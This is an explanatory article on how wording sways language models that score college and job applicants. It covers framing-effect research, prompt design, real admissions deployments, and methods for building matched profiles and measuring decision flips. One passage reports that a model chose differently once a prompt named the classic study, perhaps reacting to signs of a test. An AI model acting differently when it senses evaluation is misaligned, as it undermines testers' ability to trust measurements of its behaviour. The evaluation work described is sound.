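# How wording changes language models' decisions about applicants

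## What a framing effect is and how models decide about applicants

Universities, research programmes and employers have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read and score applications. Their decisions can show a framing effect, which is psychologists' term for a change in a decision that comes from wording while the facts stay the same. Suppose an applicant sat twenty examinations and passed eighteen. Two versions of the file are identical except that one has "passed 90% of examinations" and the other has "failed 10% of examinations". If a model admits the applicant on the first version and rejects them on the second, that is a framing effect.

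### The framing effect and its types

The idea comes from experiments on people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although it would still save 200 of the 600 people.

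Later studies used the word "framing" for rather different experiments, and their results did not agree. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) attributed the conflicting results to these differences and sorted the experiments into three types.

- **Risky choice framing** presents a certain option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, counts it among the best-established findings in psychology. Most earlier studies had found that it vanished once the text spelled out both the good and the bad half of each option. DeKay's experiment with 1,697 American adults found that it persists even then.
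- **Attribute framing** states one feature of a thing favourably or unfavourably, such as a treatment's 85% survival rate or its 15% mortality rate. People rate the thing more highly under the favourable wording. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls the effect robust but knows of no meta-analysis that gives its overall size.
- **Goal framing** stresses either what an action would gain or what failing to act would lose, usually in order to persuade. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses find very small and mostly insignificant effects.

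Attribute framing matters most for applicants because a profile, the text about an applicant that the model reads, consists largely of features. Many of these have a natural opposite, such as examinations passed or failed and deadlines met or missed. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024) gives an example from recruitment software, which can report a 90% probability of hiring someone worse than this candidate or a 10% probability of hiring someone as good or better. In the paper's experiment, 750 people acted as recruiters using such a tool, and the framing of its recommendations did not significantly influence them, so the effect is not automatic, at least in people.

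The other two types turn up less often. Risky choice framing needs a gamble, such as choosing between a solid applicant and one who might either excel or drop out. A screener who reviews one file at a time seldom faces that choice. A referee could introduce goal framing by writing that the laboratory would gain a good programmer by admitting the student, or would lose one by refusing.

Applications also involve question framing, where the decision itself is worded positively or negatively. The typology does not single out this kind of wording. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) gives a model the role of college admission officer and asks either whether it would admit a student or whether it would reject the student, using the same profile each time. A consistent model would answer yes to one question and no to the other. The institution controls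 this wording, whereas applicants and referees write most of the profile.

All of this assumes that the two wordings carry the same facts. Kühberger distinguishes equivalent descriptions from changes of emphasis, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a government expense. A personal statement that dwells on a prize and one that dwells on a bad year differ in emphasis, and a reader may reasonably respond to them differently.

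McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that choosing differently under strictly equivalent wordings need not be an error. One reason is that the choice of words can convey information. A referee who writes that a student failed two examinations, rather than passed eighteen, may be hinting at doubts, and a reader who takes the hint is responding to evidence. The other reason is that a decision-maker may have no settled preference between two options. Both points apply to admissions, where many applicants are close to the cutoff. A controlled test only partly answers the argument about hints. The tester chooses the wording, so it reveals nothing about the applicant, but a model trained on ordinary human prose may still treat it as a hint, and an applicant who loses a place over a phrase has a fair complaint whether or not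 it does.

### What goes into a decision prompt

A language model has no admissions procedure of its own. Somebody writes a prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model continues it. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, published a typical example, which they used to put synthetic college applicants before four open models: Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The prompt has four parts:

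1. The role instruction tells the model that it sits on the admissions committee of a particular college, and how selective that college is.
2. The profile lists the applicant's attributes, among them grades, test scores, type of school and activities.
3. The question asks for a decision, admit or reject, and tells the model to rely only on what the profile states.
4. The answer instruction allows one word, "admit" or "reject", and forbids any explanation.

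Parts of a prompt that never mention the applicant can still change the outcome substantially. Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% of applicants to moderately selective colleges when the role instruction gave only a selectivity band, but 33.3% when it stated each college's exact acceptance rate. This is not a framing effect, because the exact rate is a new fact, but it means that any comparison of two wordings of a profile has to keep the role instruction fixed. The answer instruction also mattered. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly every applicant when it could reply with only one word, but admitted applicants at rates that suited each tier of college when the prompt also required a short justification.

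Other systems have the model give a score. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used a seven-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The model first reasoned freely, and another prompt extracted the option it had chosen. The model can also rank several applicants in one prompt, or software can sort them by their separate scores.

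The form of a model's answer limits which framing effects a tester can detect. Suppose a favourable phrase raises an applicant's score from 11 points to 12. A yes-or-no answer will change only if the admission cutoff falls between those two scores. In a ranked list of a thousand applicants, the same one-point increase may move the applicant above dozens of others.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

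Put an identical prompt to the same model twice and the decisions may differ. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, much like rolling a weighted die. A setting known as the temperature governs how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If only two answers are possible, and *d* is the lead of "admit" over "reject" in the model's scores, then the chance of admission at temperature *T* is

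P(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of admission at a temperature of 1, so the model rejects the same applicant in about four runs out of ten. At a temperature of 0.1, the same lead gives a 98% chance.

Low temperature therefore makes repeated runs agree, but it does not protect against framing. Suppose an unfavourable phrase turns the lead of 0.4 in the model's scores into a deficit of 0.4, regardless of temperature. At a temperature of 1, the chance of admission drops from 60% to 40%, and a tester needs many runs to notice. At 0.1, it drops from 98% to 2%, and a single pair of runs will nearly always show the reversal.

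Chance can affect a decision more when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because one different word early on can lead the reasoning to another conclusion. A commercial service can also give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the top-scoring token. Rounding in the arithmetic can vary with how the servers group incoming requests, and this is enough to change the top-scoring token when the scores are close. One changed decision is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect until the tester knows how often the decision changes when the same prompt is repeated.

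### Social bias and sensitivity to format

Social bias can look like a framing effect, but it makes a decision depend on the applicant's membership of a group, such as a gender or a social class. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* tests for it separately, with profiles that differ only in whether they describe a male or a female student. A framing test instead changes the tone and keeps the facts the same. Dependence on a group may or may not be unfair. For example, Nghiem and colleagues found that their models favoured applicants from poorer families over others with similar academic records, which some admissions offices would welcome.

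Framing and social bias can interact. *DeFrame* (2026) compares the stereotype "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men" and reports that models can show different levels of bias on the two. These two statements are less closely equivalent than "90% passed" and "10% failed", since a person can be both rational and emotional.

Models also react to changes that favour nobody, such as reordering the fields in a profile or rewording the instructions neutrally. Nghiem and colleagues guarded against this by writing three versions of their question with the same meaning and shuffling the order of the attributes. If a profile's framing affects decisions, favourable wording should produce more admissions than unfavourable wording. If a neutral paraphrase changes decisions just as often, the model is probably unstable under any rewording.

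### Models in real application review

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University used a model to help review applications for its 2026 Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship. About 3,000 students applied. Fixed criteria, including a minimum grade average of 3.2 and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words, reduced the pool to about 1,200 before the model scored any applications.

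OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six points, including initiative and problem solving, for a maximum of 18. It had to give positive and negative reasons for every score, supported by excerpts from the statement. Staff had adjusted the prompt beforehand using statements the programme coordinator had scored by hand, roughly three each at high, medium and low levels. The batch took about 4.6 hours and cost $25. The coordinator went through the applicants in order of total score, checked the excerpts, flagged the strong candidates and made the selection under the office's usual criteria.

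The model's scores set the order in which the coordinator reviewed applicants, though the model didn't select anyone. The review took about four hours, or twelve seconds per applicant if it covered all 1,200. At that pace, the coordinator must have relied a good deal on the score and the excerpts. A phrase that lowers an applicant's score by two points also moves them further back in the queue.

The Purdue staff found that the model did substantially better after they reworded their rubric. The earlier version, written for human graders, looked for qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm". The new version described each score level by things a reader can point to, such as whether the applicant had applied for competitive opportunities. The staff left a systematic study of rubric wording to future work, and they ran neither a formal comparison with human graders nor a fairness audit.

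The Purdue researchers compared the totals from GPT-5.2 with those from two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.2 gave a statement 13 points or more, the average gap between the highest and lowest of the three totals was about 2 points or less. When it gave fewer than 10, the average gap was 4 points or more. Weaker statements evidently leave more to interpretation, and wording may affect their scores more, though the researchers did not test that.

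Virginia Tech uses its model more narrowly, to help score application essays. According to its *FAQs* (2025), one person and the model each score every essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points. People make all the admission decisions. If wording distorts the model's score, the likely result is that a second person reads the essay unnecessarily or that nobody catches the first reader's error.

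Juan Espinoza, the university's vice provost for enrolment management, said that "the AI is consistent", whereas human readers get tired and have bad days (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). But a model that doesn't get tired could still give the same record a different score when it is worded differently.

Nobody has a good count of the colleges that work this way. Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told Gecker that the trend is too new to gauge. Some of the uses Gecker found are clerical, such as Georgia Tech's tool for reading transfer students' transcripts. Stony Brook University is testing tools that summarise essays and recommendation letters for its admissions staff. These summaries reword the applicant's record before a person reads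 it.

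## Writing matched versions of the same applicant

To test whether wording sways a model, a tester writes a matched pair of prompts about the same applicant, with the same facts, that differ only in the wording under test. It is easy to drop a fact or add a compliment while rewriting, and either change would give the model a legitimate reason to decide differently.

### Choosing what to vary

Numbers with an exact complement are the safest choice, because anyone can confirm by subtraction, without a judgment call, that "passed 18 of 20" and "failed 2 of 20" mean the same thing.

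Changing only the framing of the question doesn't alter any facts about the applicant, because the profile stays the same. Echterhoff and colleagues used this method in BiasBuster, a 2024 set of prompts about admitting or rejecting students.

Changes of tone and layout are less certain to preserve the content. A tester who turns bullet points into paragraphs, or plain sentences into polished ones, can change the meaning without noticing. For example, many readers would take "helped to run the tutoring scheme" and "co-led the tutoring scheme" to describe different jobs. Whether two such versions are equivalent is a matter of judgement, so the tester needs a procedure for checking it.

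Adding or removing a trait, such as a prize or a year of illness, changes the applicant. Experiments that compare applications with and without a trait therefore measure how much weight a model gives it, not the effect of framing, and a different decision may be correct.

Research on framing does not always make this distinction. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 sentences in Amazon reviews. They searched for sentences with clearly positive or negative verbs and adjectives, and sorted the results by hand. GPT-4 then added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each sentence. Their example adds "although I lost all my friends on the way" to "I won the highest prize". Five people marked each resulting sentence as positive or negative overall.

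The researchers define framing broadly enough to include added information. In an applicant's file, the lost friends would be a new fact. When the researchers reworded a sentence but kept its facts, the models they tested changed their positive or negative label in fewer than 30% of cases. When they instead added a clause with different content, the label changed in about 55% of cases. These results suggest that a tester who allowed added clauses would largely be measuring the response to new content.

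WildFrame's use of real sentences is still worth copying. Invented profiles tend to sound alike and lack the hedges and odd emphases of real writing. A tester could take sentences from past personal statements, with permission and without names, and reword them without adding anything. Many will be unusable. In a sample of 300 review sentences, annotators disagreed about whether a sentence suited the test in 37.1% of cases, though they gave opposite sentiment labels to only 1%.

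### When the choice of words is evidence

Even exact complements can tell a reader different things. A referee who writes that a student failed two examinations, rather than that they passed the rest, may be hinting at doubts. Sher and McKenzie (2006) made this idea precise in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each guarantees the truth of the other. They are information equivalent only if the writer's choice between them tells the reader nothing relevant to the decision. On this argument, a reader who decides differently on logically equivalent descriptions has made a mistake only if the descriptions are also information equivalent.

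Given a total of 20, "18 passes" and "2 fails" are logically equivalent. In a later book chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie accept this but point out that nobody can give a reader the fact without also choosing how to word it. The reader therefore learns which wording somebody chose, and the fact that somebody wrote "2 fails" is not equivalent to the fact that somebody wrote "18 passes".

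The rest is Bayes' rule. Let C be a condition that matters to the decision, such as the referee's having doubts about the student. Suppose referees write "failed" more often when C holds than when it does not:

P("failed" | C) > P("failed" | not C)

Then C is more probable when the letter has "failed" than when it has "passed":

P(C | "failed") > P(C | "passed")

Suppose half of all referees have doubts, and 60% of those with doubts write about failures, compared with 20% of the others. A reader who sees "failed" should then put the chance that the referee has doubts at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. For a reader who sees "passed", the chance is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33%. If every referee chose the wording by tossing a coin, both figures would be 50%.

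People tend to mention whatever has turned out more common than they expected. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die with black and white sides six times and describe the outcome. When each colour had come up three times, 83% of the participants whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides.

Another of their experiments is closer to writing a reference letter. Participants read about a research team whose members were either leaders in their fields or plainly incompetent, and then described the team's record to a supervisor. The proportion of successful projects was the same in both cases, but participants were much more likely to give the success rate, rather than the failure rate, when the members were leaders in their fields.

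Many people also think that readers should take such hints. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. A pie chart showed that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half still thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, found that inferences of this kind are enough to produce a framing effect. Their 414 students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. One group rated a player, giving him 4.93 out of 10 if they read that he had "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 if they read that he had "missed 60%". Another group read the same descriptions but guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" guessed 42%, and those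 who read "missed" guessed 49%. The researchers then gave each guess to a new participant as background information, and told all of these participants, in the same words, that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Participants whose background figure came from the "made" group still rated the player higher, at 5.50 against 4.46.

An admissions reader can reasonably let wording change a decision when someone who knew the applicant chose the words, the choice tends to go with something relevant, and the reader has no better source for that information. A reference letter often meets these conditions, but a transcript does not, because the registrar's software prints every record the same way. Personal statements are harder to classify. Nearly every applicant will report passes rather than fails, so a reader learns little from "passed 18", but a volunteered failure is unusual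 enough that a reader might take it as a sign of candour or carelessness.

The easiest way to weaken the inference is to put the wording being tested in a transcript line, where a reader has less reason to look for an opinion behind it.

The tester can also state what is typical. In a further experiment by Leong and colleagues, 364 people rated a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, and then took a basketball quiz. In the researchers' model, the gap between the two wordings was 2.27 points for people who got every quiz question wrong and 0.56 for those who got all six right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to a similar question about a medical treatment. However, an unplanned analysis found the pattern among women, while men showed no framing effect whatever their score.

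In an admissions test, both versions could include the line "A typical applicant passes 17 courses and fails 3", which gives both numbers to avoid favouring either wording. More context may not be enough to stop the wording from affecting a language model's decision. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested choices between a safe option and a gamble, and let each model first open a limited number of cards with extra information. The gap between the two wordings shrank in most models, but it fell to within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The test used risky choices rather than descriptions of a person, so it only suggests that the same could happen with applicants.

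The most direct step is to tell the model that the wording is random, with a line such as "The records system reports either passes or fails, chosen at random for each applicant".

Such a line may also signal that the prompt is a test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the disease problem on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt did not name the original study, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named the study, the model chose the certain option in 99.4% of runs under the gains wording and 37.5% under the losses wording. The researchers could not tell whether the model was applying what it had learned about framing or reacting to the signs of a test.

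A line about random wording should therefore avoid words like "experiment", "framing" and "bias", and the tester should run every pair with and without it. If the effect shrinks with the line, the model was probably inferring something from the choice of words. If the effect stays the same, that explanation is less likely, although the model may have ignored the line.

### Templates and complementary numbers

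A template is a fixed text with gaps, and it suits any fact that fits into a slot. Malberg and colleagues used templates to produce 30,000 tests of 30 cognitive biases, set among managers rather than applicants. Adapted to admissions, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Write one profile with gaps for the details that should vary, such as the subject, the university and the number of courses.
2. Attach an instruction to each gap about what may go into it. A language model can fill the gaps that need words, and a short program can draw the numbers.
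3. Copy the profile and change the one phrase under test.
4. Fill each gap that appears in both copies once, and carry the same value over to the other copy.
5. Read a random sample of the finished pairs.

Filling the shared gaps once prevents accidental differences between the two versions, which are easy to miss. If a language model fills the two copies separately, the applicant may study physics in Leeds in one and biology in York in the other. Reading the finished tests matters even with a careful template. Malberg and colleagues inspected 300 of their tests by hand and found 3 with flaws that could affect the result. At that rate, about 300 tests in the full set would have such flaws.

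Templates produce many near-copies of one text. Malberg and colleagues compared datasets using Self-BLEU, a score that approaches 1 as the texts in a set share more of their phrases. Their own tests scored 0.72, and the student admissions prompts of Echterhoff and colleagues scored 0.96. A tester who gives a model a thousand profiles that similar may learn little beyond how it reacts to one template.

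For attribute framing, the phrase under test usually contains a number. If one version uses the value *v*, Malberg and colleagues use 1 − *v* and the opposite word in the other, so an applicant who met 90% of deadlines becomes one who missed 10%. This conversion is valid only under certain conditions.

Two versions match only if there are exactly two possible outcomes. "Failed 2 of 20 courses" does not imply 18 passes if the applicant could have withdrawn from some of them, so the profile should rule out withdrawals. For percentiles, the complement of "scored higher than 90% of candidates" is "10% of candidates scored as high or higher", not "scored lower than 10%", which ignores ties.

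Both versions need to state the total number of courses. Some researchers explain the results of the disease problem by suggesting that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". "Passed 18 courses" could likewise be read as "at least 18", whereas "passed 18 of 20" makes clear that the applicant did not pass the other two.

Rounding can also make the two versions inconsistent. Someone who passed 7 of 8 courses has a pass rate of 87.5% and a failure rate of 12.5%, which ordinary rounding turns into 88% and 13%, a total of 101%. Giving counts is safer, as is rounding one figure and subtracting it from 100 to get the other. Both versions should use the same format, because McKenzie and colleagues mention evidence that framing effects on risky choices differ between percentages and absolute numbers.

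Even in a perfect conversion, the difference in numbers is a confound. The positive version contains 18 and the negative version contains 2, so a model that associates larger numbers with better applicants would produce the same pattern as a model that reacts to "passed" and "failed". A few pairs at exactly one half help to separate these explanations, because only one word changes between "won 10 of 20 debates" and "lost 10 of 20 debates".

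### Rewriting by a language model

A template can't turn a whole CV from bullet points into fluent prose, so testers have a language model rewrite it. The value of the test then depends on how they check the rewritten CV.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) decided each candidate's facts before producing any text. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, an American database of jobs and the skills they require, and created six fictional candidates for each. Two were qualified, two borderline and two underqualified, with different skills, years of experience and achievements. They then produced a bullet-point CV for each of the 102 candidates, along with four altered versions. One pads the same facts with redundant summary, one turns the bullets into paragraphs, one polishes the tone, and one imitates the garbling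 that occurs when software extracts text from a file.

That made 510 CVs. Before any model scored them, each had to pass a gate with four conditions:

- All the required facts are still present.
- The text claims no job-relevant skill that the candidate's record does not support.
- Nothing in the text gives away whether the candidate belongs to the qualified, borderline or underqualified tier.
- The rewriting did not depend on the model that will score the result.

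Of the 510 CVs, 505 passed the gate. It applies fixed rules, so the same CV always gets the same result and other researchers can repeat the check. For comparisons between two candidates of the same tier, Chen and Xiao also required the original CVs to have the same number of required skills, relevant tasks and years of experience. Their main finding is that even the most accurate model reversed 29.6% of its decisions between candidates. This would mean little if the rewriting had changed the candidates' qualifications.

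The condition about the scoring model is there because a tester who keeps rewriting a CV until the model's decision changes will eventually find a framing effect. It also makes sense to rewrite the CVs with a different model from the one that scores them, since Chen and Xiao cite research on a model's preference for CVs it wrote itself.

Rules of this kind check skills and facts but not praise. A polished CV that calls an ordinary summer job "outstanding" would pass, because its skills and facts are unchanged. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to address this weakness with ratings. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, consists of 24,070 decisions from moral dilemmas, medical triage, American court cases and conflicts between social roles, but includes no applicants. Each decision has rewritten versions. Some stress a value such as security, some make the consequences feel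 near or distant, and some use more vivid language.

The instructions for rewriting a text to stress a value are a good template for an admissions test. They allowed the rewriting model to change emphasis, tone, phrasing and sentence flow. It could not add facts, risks, people or outcomes, name the value, or recommend an option, and it had to keep the text about the same length.

Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then rated each version from 1 to 5 on whether it kept the original facts, had a noticeable slant in the intended direction, avoided openly arguing for one option, and read naturally. To pass, a version needed at least 3 for keeping the facts and avoiding advocacy, and at least 2 for the other two. If a version failed, a different model tried again, and the researchers discarded the version if that attempt failed too. Chen and Xiao's gate doesn't include a question about the slant. The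 question is useful because if no reader can tell which version is the favourable one, treating both alike doesn't show that a model resists framing.

Three researchers with training in linguistics rated versions on the same scales to check whether the model's ratings could replace human ones. The correlation between the model's ratings and the researchers' average, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, was 0.81 for naturalness, 0.77 for the slant, 0.75 for avoiding advocacy and 0.62 for keeping the facts. The model therefore agreed least with people on whether the facts were kept, which matters most in a framing test.

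The benchmark can give full marks to a rewrite that changes the content. In one of its own examples, the original text is about sacrificing a child to avert a disaster, and mentions the harm to the child and the family. The rewrite leaves out the family and adds a judgment: "The weight of this existential threat is now undeniable." It still received full marks on every question. The pass mark for facts is also lenient, since a score of 3 allows one or two peripheral details to be added or dropped. Testers should accept no such changes in an application, where one more failed course can decide the outcome.

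Hwang and colleagues first recorded what a model chose on the original text and then slanted the wording towards the other option. This is a good way to find out whether wording can overturn a decision, and their average of 28.6% changed decisions comes from tests of this kind. For applicants, it is better to write a favourable and an unfavourable version of every profile, regardless of what the model chose at first. Hwang and colleagues also made a second copy of each scenario with the two options swapped, in case a model favours whichever comes first, and this precaution is worth copying.

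### A worked example: 18 of 20 courses

Suppose the fact sheet for an applicant records that the person took 20 chemistry courses over three years, passed 18 and failed 2. The tester writes four versions of one sentence:

- Neutral: "Over three years the applicant took 20 chemistry courses, passing 18 and failing 2."
- Positive: "Over three years the applicant took 20 chemistry courses and passed 18 of them."
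- Negative: "Over three years the applicant took 20 chemistry courses and failed 2 of them."
- Paraphrased: "In three years the applicant took 20 chemistry courses: 18 passes and 2 fails."

Each version has 14 words and is followed by the same line, "Every course ended in a pass or a fail." The rest of the profile, the role instruction and the question stay the same.

The positive and negative versions form the matched pair. The paraphrased version is a neutral rewording that serves as a paraphrase control. The tester compares it with the neutral version to measure how much any change of words affects the decision. For longer texts, Hwang and colleagues made their paraphrases by translating a passage into another language and back.

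The neutral version may not be rated halfway between the positive and negative versions. Leong and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings overall when they saw both percentages, and they cite earlier work in which such descriptions led to relatively favourable judgements. This does not affect the comparison between the positive and negative versions.

Suppose a language model, asked for a favourable version, returns this: "The applicant excelled in chemistry, passing 18 demanding courses over three years." Checking each version against the fact sheet would reveal the problem here, which a hurried tester might miss because the sentence reads well.

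| Fact | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Paraphrased | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 courses taken | stated | stated | stated | stated | missing |
| 18 passed | stated | stated | follows from 20 − 2 | stated | stated |
| 2 failed | stated | follows from 20 − 18 | stated | stated | missing |
| Subject is chemistry | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Period is three years | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
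| Anything added | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | "excelled", "demanding" |

The positive version leaves out the total, so readers can't work out that the applicant failed two courses. It also calls the courses "demanding" and says the applicant "excelled", neither of which is in the fact sheet. If the model admits this applicant and rejects the one in the negative version, it may just be responding to a better record.

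A half-repaired version is harder to catch: "The applicant excelled in chemistry, passing 18 of 20 courses over three years." It restores all the facts and adds no new skill, so it could pass a gate like Chen and Xiao's. A rater using the scale from FRAGILE might call "excelled" mildly suggestive, which earns a 4 for avoiding advocacy, well above the pass mark. Only the last row of the table catches it, so a person should read the short phrases under test word by word, even when software checks everything else.

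### Common faults

The faults that spoil matched pairs are mostly small, and a tester can look for them one at a time.

- One version is longer. Favourable rewrites tend to grow, because it is easier to elaborate on a success than on a failure. Chen and Xiao treat padding as a separate kind of change, and a tester who wants to study tone should keep the word counts close.
- A fact has disappeared. Totals, dates and qualifications such as "part-time" are the likeliest to go, since a sentence reads more smoothly without them. A fact that the reader can calculate from the others has not disappeared, provided that the calculation has only one answer.
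- Praise or blame has crept in. Adjectives are easy to spot, but small words do the same work. "Failed only 2 of 20" excuses the applicant and "failed as many as 2 of 20" accuses them.
- The sentence contains a double negative. "Did not fail 18 of 20 courses" could mean that the applicant passed 18, or that the number of failures was something other than 18. *DeFrame* cites evidence that language models frequently misinterpret negation, so a changed decision might come from a misreading. Lior and colleagues had to sort their review sentences by hand partly because of phrases like "did not enjoy", where a search for positive verbs finds a complaint.
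- Two things have changed at once. If the favourable version also moves the grades to the top of the profile, the tester cannot tell whether the wording or the position made the difference.

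## Measuring whether a decision changed

With matched pairs in hand, the tester collects the model's decisions and works out how much of the difference between them comes from the wording. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the form of the model's answer, such as yes or no, a score or a ranking.
2. Code every answer as admit or reject.
3. Run each version several times, each time in a separate conversation.
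4. Compare within applicants, matching each person's decision under positive wording with the same person's decision under negative wording.

### Choosing the answer format

A model can appear more or less sensitive to differences between CVs depending on the answer format. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six formats on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they started with a CV that had all the required qualifications, then made versions that lacked up to three of them or added up to three preferred ones. Four open-weight models judged each CV 20 times. The audit indicates how large a difference each format can detect, but it doesn't measure framing effects, because the edits change the applicant's qualifications.

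The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's average judgement fell after the CV lost one or three required qualifications. For yes/no answers, the average is the share of runs in which the model shortlisted the CV.

| Model | Qualifications removed | Yes/no | Score 1–5 | Score 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | one | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| MiniMax-M3 | three | 5 | 10 | 13 |
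| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | one | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | three | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | one | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | three | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | one | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | three | 11 | 13 | 14 |

If Nemotron's yes/no answers barely change when three qualifications are missing, they are unlikely to change in response to a phrase. A yes/no test that finds no framing effect may therefore have been too coarse to detect one. The table somewhat overstates the sensitivity of the 0–100 scale, because it counts any fall in the average, however small, and random variation alone would lower about half of the averages.

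A finer scale is not always better, though. When MiniMax-M3 judged the backend engineer, its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed, yet it shortlisted every version in every yes/no run. That fall matters only to an institution that acts on the scores. The tester should therefore use the same format as the real system and, if the budget allows, collect scores in separate runs. Yes/no tests also need applicants near the cutoff, because favourable wording can't raise the admission rate of someone the model already admits in every run.

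Turning scores into decisions requires a cutoff, and models use the same scale differently. Roy and his co-authors found the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes/no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Even the best cutoff reproduced those answers with only about 78% accuracy for DeepSeek and 80% for GPT-OSS, averaging its accuracy on the CVs each model shortlisted and its accuracy on those it rejected. The tester should fix the cutoff before looking at any results, because a cutoff chosen afterwards can create a framing effect or hide one.

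The audit also included a checklist on which the model marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected only some of the removed ones, from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek.

### Order effects in pairs and lists

When a model compares applicants with one another, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. In the same audit, all four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues also showed the models four CVs in all 24 possible orders, and the models were most likely to pick the strongest CV when it came last.

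Earlier models mostly had the opposite preference. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions. They chose the first CV in 63.5% of about 30,700 decisions. The preference for the first CV was statistically significant in 21 models, and the remaining model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, preferred the second.

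In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank four applications at a time. Being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 places on average.

The direction of the order effect varies, so a tester cannot correct for it by assuming that the first applicant has an advantage. Every pair should appear in both orders, and in a list each applicant should occupy each position equally often. When an applicant's wording changes, their position and competitors must stay the same. Scoring each applicant alone avoids the problem. Chen and Xiao did this, then checked which of two candidates had scored higher.

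Comparing applicants in pairs can also magnify small preferences. The models Rozado tested picked the CV with a woman's name in 56.9% of pairs, but when they scored the same CVs one at a time, men's and women's names received nearly the same scores. A model that must pick one CV will turn even a slight preference into a decision, so a flip rate from pairs is weak evidence about a system that scores applicants separately.

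### Coding and repeating the answers

Coding answers as "admit" or "reject" matters most when the question changes. "Yes" to "Should we admit this applicant?" and "no" to "Should we reject this applicant?" both mean admit. If the tester compared only the words "yes" and "no", a consistent model would appear to contradict itself every time.

Refusals and unclear answers need their own category. Rozado had to discard about 0.4% of responses, and Vohra and Ravikiran's software couldn't read a similar share. Losses this small hardly matter if they fall evenly on both wordings. But if a model refuses mainly when the question mentions rejection, dropping the refusals would leave a different group of applicants for each wording. The tester should report the number of missing answers for each wording and drop an applicant from both wordings or from neither.

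Each run needs a separate conversation because a model that can see its previous answer may stick to it. For this reason, Rozado cleared the conversation between requests. Alternating the positive and negative wordings is also safer than running all of one before the other, because the provider may change the model partway through.

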